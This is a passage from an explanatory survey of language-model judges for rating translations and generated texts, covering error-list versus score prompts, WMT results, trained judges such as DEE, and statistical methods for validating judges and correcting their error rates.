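Kocmi and Federmann tested several prompts for rating translations with GPT models on WMT's 2022 data, which cover 54 sets in three language pairs. They later tested GEMBA-MQM on the same data, using a program to compute scores from its error lists. The table gives the percentage of system pairs that each prompt, used without reference translations, put in the same order as human annotators did.

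| Output requested | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Score from 0 to 100, with other instructions | 89.1 | 87.6 |
| One to five stars | 89.1 | 84.3 |
| One of five quality labels | 91.2 | 62.0 |
| List of errors (GEMBA-MQM) | 89.4 | 86.5 |

GPT-4 ranked systems slightly better when asked for an error list than with the simplest score prompt, but asking for quality labels worked better than either. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked systems slightly worse with the error list than with either prompt that asked for a 0–100 score.

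The details of the list prompt mattered as much as the format. An earlier version of GEMBA-MQM, which had one more error category, reached 89.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.3 points higher than the final version. GEMBA-MQM also includes three demonstrations, while the other prompts have none, so even GPT-4's small gain over the simplest prompt may not come from listing errors.

### News summaries

Kartáč and colleagues compared OpeNLGauge with other judges on QAGS, a collection of news summaries that people had checked for factual consistency. Some of these judges give only a score. G-Eval prompts GPT-4 many times and combines the answers, while Themis is a trained judge that adds a short comment to its score. The table shows correlations with the human scores.

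| Judge | Lists errors? | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpeNLGauge, five models | yes | 0.689 | 0.579 |
| Themis | no | 0.684 | 0.613 |
| OpeNLGauge, distilled version | yes | 0.651 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4 | no | 0.637 | 0.532 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | no | 0.611 | 0.532 |
| TIGERScore | yes | 0.504 | 0.446 |
| InstructScore | yes | 0.072 | 0.057 |

OpeNLGauge did better than GPT-4 and about as well as Themis. However, it averages the scores of five models, and averaging can improve accuracy whether or not the models list errors. Individually, all five models had higher Kendall correlations than GPT-4, but some had lower Spearman correlations.

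OpeNLGauge's results don't isolate the effect of the error list, because the researchers didn't also ask the same five models for scores alone. The results also don't show that adding up severities works well, because the models can give any score after listing the errors.

Different evaluators did best on other tasks. Themis was the most accurate on SummEval, another set of summaries, and GPT-4 was the most accurate on dialogues. OpeNLGauge did best on simplified texts.

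### Systems and segments at WMT 2025

A judge's apparent accuracy also depends on whether it ranks whole systems or individual translations. For WMT 2025, Lavie and colleagues asked twelve general-purpose models for quality scores. They measured agreement on systems with *soft pairwise accuracy*, a version of pairwise accuracy that accounts for how certain each difference between two systems is.

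| Evaluator | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, without references | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1, which measures similarity to a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| AutoLQA, which writes error reports | 0.707 | 0.398 |
| EnsembleSlick, which gives scores | 0.600 | 0.478 |
| Sentinel-cand, which sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 judged systems better than YiSi-1 did, but individual segments worse. Averaging scores over many segments removes much of their random error, so a judge can rate systems accurately even if its scores for single texts are unreliable.

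Phrase developed both AutoLQA and EnsembleSlick, which use trained GPT models. AutoLQA's error reports ranked systems better than EnsembleSlick did, but ranked segments worse. This may be because AutoLQA reports few errors, so many translations get the same perfect score. But EnsembleSlick also includes other models, so the output format isn't the only difference. On the two language pairs without references, EnsembleSlick ranked both systems and segments better.

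The segment figures call for caution because a judge can evidently do well on this measure without checking the translation against anything. Sentinel-cand scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1, even though it receives neither the source nor a reference and so can't determine whether a fluent translation has the right meaning.

### How a wrong report can give the right score

When a program computes a score from an error list, mistakes in the list can cancel out. The judge's penalty differs from the human penalty by

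difference = points for invented errors − points for missed errors + changes in severity

where the last term covers errors that both the judge and the human found. For example, the weather forecast's score stays the same if a judge marks "warmer" as a major error instead of "dry", or if it grades "dry" as minor but invents four minor errors. An editor who followed either report would change correct words.

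Almaghout and colleagues compared error counts and spans as well as scores. Counting major and minor errors separately shows when a judge has reported five minor errors instead of one major error. Comparing spans shows when a judge has reported the right number of major errors but in the wrong places. Perrella and colleagues studied precision and recall, which measure invented and missed errors separately.

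Cancellation also helps explain how judges with poor error lists can rank systems well. Suppose system A makes 1,000 minor errors in a test and system B makes 2,000. A judge finds 40% of them and falsely reports another 500 for each system. It reports 400 + 500 = 900 errors for A and 800 + 500 = 1,300 for B, so it ranks them correctly, although more than half of its reports on A are false. The ranking can fail if the judge makes more false reports for one system than for the other. If A uses unusual but correct wording and the judge falsely reports 1,000 errors for it, A's total rises to 1,400 and the judge wrongly ranks B above A.

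Averaging helps less when judging a single text. In the ORBIT study, Popov and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 with the GEMBA-MQM prompt reported only 19.9% of the errors that linguists had marked. It put the better of two translations first in 60.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With a prompt based on the MQM guidelines, it found 22.2% of the errors and ordered 63.0% of pairs correctly. However, the results for the RATE prompt with inline examples showed that a better error list does not always come with a better ranking of translations.

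### Judges trained to write reports

Zhang and colleagues designed DEE to be faster than InstructScore and TIGERScore, the trained judges from 2023, and to cover newer problems such as invented facts and toxic language. DEE is a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on GPT-4's reports on the AntEval texts and set aside 1,000 of the 15,000 texts for testing.

In its detection stage, DEE names the broad categories of error in a text, usually in fewer than 10 tokens. The same model then uses these categories to write the full report and score.

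For the test, experts scored each text from 0 to 5 on three qualities. The table gives Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, between their scores and each judge's.

| Judge | Posts | Dialogues | Paraphrases | Stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEE | 51.8 | 48.2 | 18.8 | 52.5 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4, asked for one score | 46.5 | 42.5 | 21.2 | 48.5 | 42.1 |
| TIGERScore | 29.9 | 39.3 | 18.2 | 11.3 | 28.8 |
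| InstructScore | 31.8 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 25.4 | 21.7 |
| Llama 2, asked for one score | 20.1 | 28.6 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 19.7 |

TIGERScore was more accurate than InstructScore on average and on the QAGS summaries, but InstructScore did better on stories. Neither matched GPT-4's single score on any of the four tasks. InstructScore's correlation on QAGS was nearly zero, possibly because it uses references and a correct summary can differ a lot from the reference.

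DEE beat GPT-4 on three of the four tasks. This could be because DEE writes error reports or because it was trained on thousands of texts from the same four applications, which GPT-4 was not, so the result doesn't show that reports are more accurate than scores. Training the same Llama model to give only a score would help separate the two explanations, as would comparing the scores in GPT-4's own reports with the experts' scores.

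Zhang and colleagues tested DEE with parts removed. A version that wrote reports without the detection stage averaged 41.9, no better than GPT-4 did with a single score. So writing reports, even after training on similar texts, is not enough to explain DEE's lead.

The detection stage alone reached 51.5, more than the full report. Its score only separates faulty texts from fault-free ones, so a yes-or-no answer may agree with experts at least as well as a score based on a detailed list of errors. When the researchers left the reports out of the training data, the detection stage's result fell to 48.8. Learning to write reports may therefore have helped DEE detect errors, although leaving them out also meant less training data.

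DEE's clearest advantage is speed. InstructScore and TIGERScore took more than 200 milliseconds per text, which the researchers considered too slow to check texts before users see them. DEE's detection stage was about as fast as evaluators based on much smaller models.

### Using a report to repair a text

A list of errors should help a program correct a text, because it shows what to change. WMT 2025 tested this with 6,000 translations from English into six languages. Participants received each translation with its error spans marked and an automatic quality score, and had to correct it with as few changes as possible.

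The organisers measured improvement with CometKiwi, which usually gives scores between 0 and 1. They also ran two baselines with Google's Gemma 3 model.

| System | How it used the quality information | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI-S1 | Used the score to choose which model should retranslate the text | +0.020 |
| Phrase-S1 | Ignored it | +0.003 |
| Gemma 3, correcting | Corrected the translation using errors marked by xCOMET-XL | 0.000 |
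| Gemma 3, retranslating | Ignored it | 0.000 |
| Pacifico | Turned it into written explanations, which Gemini 1.5 Pro used to correct the text | −0.006 |
| SurreyPAI-S2 | Replaced the marked words with blanks, which a model then filled | −0.011 |

Only two entries did better than the baselines. The winner relied on the score to choose a model, and the runner-up used no quality information at all. SurreyPAI-S2, which depended most directly on the error spans, came last. (Phrase's other two entries also ignored the quality information and made the translations worse on average.)

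One likely reason is that automatic error spans are often wrong. In the span task that year, xCOMET-XL had an average precision of only 19%, even with access to references. Replacing its spans with blanks would often delete correct words.

Errors also depend on each other. In the weather forecast, changing "thunderstorms" to "sunshine" makes the verb "is" correct. A program that repaired each span separately would also change "is" to "are" and write "sunshine are likely".

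The results were better where the original translations were worse. On Icelandic, every entry except SurreyPAI-S2 raised the average score, and Pacifico raised it by 0.019. Pacifico also gained about twice as much per edit as SurreyPAI-S1, whose figures imply that it rewrote most of the text. The amount of rewriting matters if a person has already approved part of the translation.

The test shows that a text generator can do better by starting again than by following a poor error report. It doesn't show that accurate reports would be useless for repair, because it used automatic reports of doubtful quality and an automatic metric scored the results. The *MQM-APE* experiments point to a similar problem, since many of the corrections that models preferred were not improvements.

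### Summaries for developers

A developer with thousands of faulty texts can't read every report. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, had a model group the problems and count how often each occurred. Their method has two steps:

1. The model sees the task, the correct answer and a faulty output, and describes the most important problem.
2. It goes through these descriptions one at a time. For each, it either adds one to the count of an existing problem type or creates a new type.

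For a task of rewriting toxic sentences, GPT-4o's summary listed 12 cases of insufficiently reduced toxicity, 6 of the wrong language and 5 of changed meaning. The human summary listed 7, 6 and 5 cases of the same types.

The researchers compared the models' individual error descriptions with human ones for 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to decide whether two descriptions matched. GPT-4o's description matched the human one in 66.3% of cases, and the small Qwen 2.5 1.5B model's matched in 30.7%.

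According to an earlier version of *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), GPT-4o matched the human description for 94.1% of outputs in a task that turned pizza orders into structured data, but only 19.0% for questions about everyday life. Some mismatches were not mistakes. For example, a person noted that an answer had reached its length limit, while GPT-4o described it as incomplete.

The grouping was less reliable than the descriptions. Chirkova and colleagues measured it with the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial data but only 0.14 on the real outputs. People can reasonably group the same problems in different ways, but a developer still can't rely on the counts being exact.

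#### Does the summary help?

In a case study, the researchers built simple programs for three tasks and revised each one twice, using only GPT-4.1's summaries of the problems.

| Task | Original accuracy | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding dates | 4% | 30% | 62% |
| Sorting words | 0% | 80% | 86% |
| Recommending films | 78% | 80% | 80% |

The most common problem in the date task was that the scoring program rejected correct answers. It expected "(A)", but the model wrote "(A) 10/15/1924". The summary pointed to this simple fault in the program, whereas the score of 4% alone could have suggested that the model didn't understand dates. In the word task, many lists were incomplete, and the researchers raised the limit on answer length.

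This is the clearest practical benefit in these experiments, but the case study had no comparison group. A developer who read ten failed answers might have noticed the same faults.

The method also differs from a reference-free error report because the judge had the correct answer and saw only outputs that had already failed an automatic test. Chirkova and colleagues kept this filter because models tended to report nonexistent problems in correct outputs. They also asked for only one problem per text, since GPT-4o tended to list three regardless of how many there were. The method can run without correct answers if the model has enough knowledge of the task, but the results above don't show how well that would work.

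### When a score is enough

A score is faster and usually cheaper to produce than an error report because the judge writes only a few tokens, although a reasoning model may still write a lot before it answers. Scores are also easy to average and rank.

Fewer things can also go wrong with a single score, because a program only has to find a number in the answer. With an error report, it has to read the format, find each quotation in the text and convert the severities to points. When Kocmi and Federmann asked for single verdicts, almost every combination of model and prompt gave unusable answers less than 1% of the time.

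The same difference in scores can mean different things depending on which model is the judge. Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' average scores must be for an 80% chance that human scores also differ significantly. The gap was 1.9 points for DeepSeek-V3, 3.7 for Claude 4 and 6.1 for GPT-4.1. A 3-point lead is therefore large enough when DeepSeek-V3 is the judge, but not when GPT-4.1 is.

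Scores also become less reliable when developers train text generators to raise them. When Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems that might have been trained this way, the COMET-22 metric's agreement with human rankings rose from 0.709 to 0.770. Computing the score from an error report wouldn't remove this risk.

The choice depends on what the user will do with the result:

| Purpose | Suitable output |
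|---|---|
| Rank text generators or track average quality | score |
| Choose which texts a person should check | score, or a yes-or-no answer |
| Correct a text by hand | error report |
| Find out why a generator fails | error reports, grouped by problem |
| Reject texts with one particular kind of error | error report, or a direct question about that error |

A developer can also combine the two, as DEE does, by running a quick check on every text and requesting reports only for those that fail. If 10% of 10,000 texts fail, the judge writes 1,000 reports instead of 10,000. However, a faulty text that passes the quick check gets no report.

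## How should a judge be validated and its error rates corrected?

A judge's accuracy depends on the texts, the prompt and the people it is compared with, so published results can't show how well it will work on a new task. A developer has to test it on texts like the ones it will check. The same test supplies the numbers needed to correct the judge's results, such as its estimate of how many forecasts contain an error.

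### A validation procedure

1. Define the decision that depends on the report. If a weather service will publish every forecast in which the judge finds no major error, it needs to know how many of those forecasts contain one. If editors will read every report, false alarms matter more.
2. Draw a sample that includes texts the judge passed as well as texts it flagged. Checking only flagged texts reveals false alarms but no missed errors.
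3. Have at least two people annotate the sample independently, without seeing the judge's report. Their agreement with each other is the benchmark for the judge.
4. Measure each error category and severity separately. On WMT's 2023 data, for example, Almaghout and colleagues found that two people had an F1 of 0.36 on omissions, while the four models ranged from 0.06 to 0.30. A category that occurs in 2% of texts will appear only about four times in a random sample of 200, so rare but serious errors need extra examples.
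5. Repeat the test after any change of model or prompt. The new judge can run on the texts that people have already annotated, so this costs little. A new text generator is more expensive to test because people have to annotate its texts first.

The sample needs to include texts that look safe, because they may also contain errors. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three models translate Buddhist scriptures from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Metzger ranked the 46,479 translations by a rough estimate of risk and sampled 500 from each of six risk levels. Three other models, which were given a published translation, found errors in 49.6% of the group ranked riskiest and 10.0% of the group ranked safest.

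The sample as a whole had an error rate of 18.1%, which was too high for the full collection. The riskiest group made up a sixth of the sample but only 1% of the collection. Weighting each group by its true size lowered the estimate to 12.2%. (These labels came from models, and Metzger checked them against 500 labels made by hand.)

### Why the raw error rate misleads

Suppose a judge flags 18% of forecasts as faulty. Validation shows that it catches 55% of faulty forecasts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The share of faulty forecasts is then 26%, as the counts for 1,000 forecasts show:

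| | Faulty | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 143 | 37 | 180 |
| Passed | 117 | 703 | 820 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

To derive the correction, let *r* be the true share of faulty texts, *t* the share of faulty texts that the judge flags, and *f* the share of good texts that it flags. The share of all texts that it flags, *p*, is the sum of its correct and false flags:

*p* = *t* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*) × *r*

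Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.26

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They point out that the raw rate can be too high or too low. With this judge, it is right only if exactly 10% of forecasts are faulty. If a better generator reduced the true rate from 26% to 2%, the flagged share would fall only from 18% to 6%, because most of the remaining flags would be false alarms.

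Estimates of *t* and *f* also depend on correct weighting. If people annotate 100 flagged and 100 passed forecasts, they will find about 79 faulty forecasts among the flagged and 14 among the passed. The judge then seems to catch 79 of 93 faulty forecasts, or 85%. But each passed forecast in the sample represents more forecasts than each flagged one, and weighting them accordingly gives the true figure of 55%.

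The formula needs a yes-or-no verdict for each text, such as whether it contains a major error. It also assumes that the human verdicts are correct, so if the annotators overlook many errors, as WMT's did, the corrected rate estimates the share of texts those annotators would have marked.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Suppose people annotate 200 random forecasts and find 60 faulty and 140 good. The judge flagged 33 of the faulty ones (55%) and 7 of the good ones (5%). Such small counts could easily have turned out differently. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty in *t* and *f* when they calculate the variance of the corrected rate:

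variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *r*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀] / (*t* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of texts the judge checks, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of faulty and good texts that people annotated. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance to each side. (The published interval also adjusts the counts slightly for small samples.) For a judge that has checked 10,000 forecasts, the formula gives:

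| Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw rate, 18% | 17–19% |
| Corrected rate, 26%, if *t* and *f* were known exactly | 24–28% |
| Corrected rate, with *t* and *f* from 2,000 annotated forecasts | 23–29% |
| Corrected rate, with *t* and *f* from 200 annotated forecasts | 17–35% |

The raw rate has the narrowest interval, but it doesn't contain the true rate. Running the judge on more texts would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the 200 human annotations.

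The denominator, *t* − *f*, is known as *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and faulty texts equally often. Dividing by a *J* of 0.5 doubles any mistake in the numerator, and dividing by 0.1 multiplies it by ten.

### When the rates differ between systems

A judge's *t* and *f* can differ between text generators, so measuring them on one generator and using them for both can bias a comparison. Suppose 26% of each generator's forecasts are faulty, but the second makes more obvious errors, so the judge catches 65% of its faulty forecasts, compared with 55% for the first. The judge flags 20.6% of the second generator's forecasts. Correcting this with the first generator's rates gives 31.2%, so the second generator looks 5 points worse although both have the same rate of faulty forecasts. A judge that favours its own texts would cause the same problem.

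Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
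| Corrected, same rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate rates for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, which was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. The judge's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate rates for each model avoided the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful.

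The mathematics result shows the risk of relying on a significance test. The judge's *J* did not differ significantly between the two models (0.40 and 0.52), yet using shared error rates for both still gave a confident estimate of a difference where almost none existed. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or varies, instead of choosing the correction that gives the most welcome result.

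### Combining human and judge labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human annotations only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if the 200 forecasts are a random sample, the annotations also give a direct estimate of the share of faulty forecasts, which is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Two other methods use the annotations for both purposes.

#### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* starts with the human estimate and uses the judge to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Fiedler gives the formula for a refined version, PPI++:

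estimate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all texts − judge's rate in the sample)

In the example, the judge flagged 40 of the 200 sampled forecasts (20%) but only 18% of all 10,000, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many faulty forecasts. The weight *λ* determines how much the judge's flags affect the estimate. A weight of about 0.65 minimises the variance here, so the estimate is 30% + 0.65 × (18% − 20%) = 28.7%.

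| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations only | 30% | 24–36% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 26% | 17–35% |
| PPI++ | 28.7% | 23–34% |

The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human annotations alone, so using the judge with this correction makes the estimate less precise. Using the judge with PPI++ improves the estimate about as much as adding 95 human annotations would. That is a modest gain from 10,000 verdicts, but the judge in this example misses almost half of the faulty texts.

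PPI++ also works better with a poor judge, because *λ* shrinks towards 0 as *J* does, so the estimate relies more on the human annotations. In Fiedler's biology test, it at least identified Gemma as the better model, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

The drawback is that each generator needs its own annotated sample, which has to resemble the texts the judge will check. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains valid when the share of faulty texts differs between the annotated sample and the texts being checked, as long as *t* and *f* stay the same. Fiedler's results show that *t* and *f* can change a lot.

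#### Constrained maximum likelihood

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates *r*, *t* and *f* together by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values that would make the observed data most probable. The data are the counts of the four combinations of human and judge verdicts in the annotated sample, plus the number of texts that the judge flagged and passed outside that sample.

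With few annotations, this method can produce implausible values for the judge's error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict *t* and *f* to ranges calculated from the annotated sample. In the forecast example, the judge caught 33 of 60 faulty texts, which would limit *t* to between roughly 48% and 62%. Annotating more texts narrows the ranges.

The restriction makes the estimate more stable but can bias it if the true rate lies outside the range. The researchers analysed a simpler version in which *t* and *f* are fixed at single values. If those values are wrong, the bias remains however much data the developer collects, so the method is most useful when annotations are scarce. When faulty texts are rare, a wrong value for *f* biases the estimate more than an equally wrong value for *t*.

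Shen and colleagues measured success by *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, their method's error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Adding 10% more human annotations would give about the same improvement. A second version groups the texts by how confident the judge is and estimates the rates separately in each group. It reduced the error by up to 23% on toxic comments and by more than 30% on unsafe answers when there were few annotations.

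The researchers found these gains with yes-or-no verdicts about whole texts and did not test error lists. Their theory also doesn't cover the full method, which uses the same annotations both to set the ranges and to estimate the rates.

### Can a judge replace an annotator?

Correcting a rate doesn't show whether the judge's individual verdicts are good enough to use in place of a person's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test for this. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts:

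1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each text, check whether the judge or the omitted annotator agrees better with the remaining annotators. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge does significantly better than the omitted annotator minus an allowance, *ε*, for the fact that the judge is cheaper. The researchers suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

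Suppose that on 100 forecasts, the omitted annotator agrees better with the others on 15, the judge does so on 10, and they tie on 75. The annotator leads by 5 forecasts in 100, or 0.05. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins clearly, but with 0.1, its advantage after the allowance is not statistically significant. A judge can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the person it replaces.

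Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With a suitable prompt, at least one model passed on nine of them. When rating summaries, however, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for factual consistency and fluency. This difference is another reason to validate each error type separately.

The test is unreliable when annotators disagree. If the remaining annotators contradict each other, chance largely determines whether the judge or the omitted annotator matches them better, so even a good judge may not win by a statistically significant margin. If the annotators are careless, a mediocre judge may match the group better than any of them does. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, using more texts and an allowance below 0.1. Almaghout and colleagues, whose models most often beat people where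 people agreed least, note that this problem affects their own results.

The test poses a further difficulty for error reports because it scores a judge on agreement with the annotators. Calderon and colleagues prove that, under it, the ideal judge for yes-or-no verdicts always gives the majority's answer. A judge therefore scores lower when it reports a real error that most annotators missed.

The original test also requires all annotators to label the same texts, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human annotations for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, the models passed in about half of the cases, depending mainly on the task. About 100 texts were often enough for the test.

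### People revising a judge's report

A judge can assist annotators instead of replacing them, by marking errors for them to correct. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators evaluate English–German translations in which GPT-4 had already marked errors. The translators corrected the marks and then scored each translation.

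| | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |

The time per error fell by more than half, mainly because there were more marked errors. Most of them came from GPT-4, which had marked 1.51 per segment. The translators' working time fell by only 10%.

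People could save more by skipping the translations that the judge passed. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that this would cut the budget by up to 24% and hardly change the ranking of translation systems. They also report that translators rarely marked any errors in these translations, which they take as a sign that GPT-4 misses few. But the translators had seen that GPT-4 marked nothing, which may have made them less careful. Only annotators who don't know the judge's verdict can show how many errors it missed.

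*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) compared how professional translators revised automatic and human MQM annotations. The translators did not know where the annotations came from. The table shows the English–German results as a percentage of the errors in the first report.

| First report by | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 10 | 6 | 83 | 41 |
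| Another translator | 21 | 12 | 67 | 55 |
| A model | 25 | 28 | 48 | 202 |

Translators deleted errors marked by a model only slightly more often than errors marked by a colleague. They added far more errors to the models' reports than to colleagues' reports because the models had marked few. People working on their own found 2.7 times as many errors as the models. Starting from a model's report saved 2% of the time for English–German and 12% for Chinese–English. In all but one comparison, it also brought the annotations closer to those from two rounds of human work.

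In the ORBIT study, experts marked 26% more errors than before after reading the judge's reports. In the study by Riley and colleagues, translators who looked at their own annotations again, without a report, increased their error counts by about 19% for Chinese–English and 31% for English–German. A second look might therefore explain the whole increase in the ORBIT study, which had no group that revised its annotations without a report.

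Popov and colleagues also gave the reports to a second group of experts before that group started marking. These experts marked 6.0 errors per translation, close to the 5.6 that the first group had marked unaided. The reports mostly affected the marking of small errors. In the first group, the number of major errors marked rose only from 1.00 to 1.11 per translation, although the average accuracy score fell from 76.6 to 72.3 out of 100.

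#### Do people simply accept what the judge marked?

A person who trusts the judge too much can keep its false alarms and overlook errors it did not mark. To test whether people keep false alarms, Riley and colleagues marked random words as major errors. Translators left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. A few translators were responsible for much of this, including one who kept 78.8%. A judge's own false alarms are probably harder to spot, because a judge usually marks something that looks suspicious.

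Zouhar and colleagues tested for overlooked errors with the same kind of attention test that Kocmi and colleagues used for ESA. They put random words in a translation and left them unmarked in GPT-4's report. Translators marked these words in 71% of cases with the report and 56% without it, so the report did not make them less attentive to obvious errors. But they gave the damaged translation a lower score in only 76% of cases with the report, compared with 86% without it. Translators with the report made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not become more trusting over time.

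Planted errors of both kinds can identify annotators who accept too much, as long as the planted errors are removed before the data is used. But even with this check, a judge's reports that people have revised aren't suitable for validating that same judge. If people keep some of its false alarms and overlook some of the errors it missed, the judge will agree with the revised annotations more than it should.
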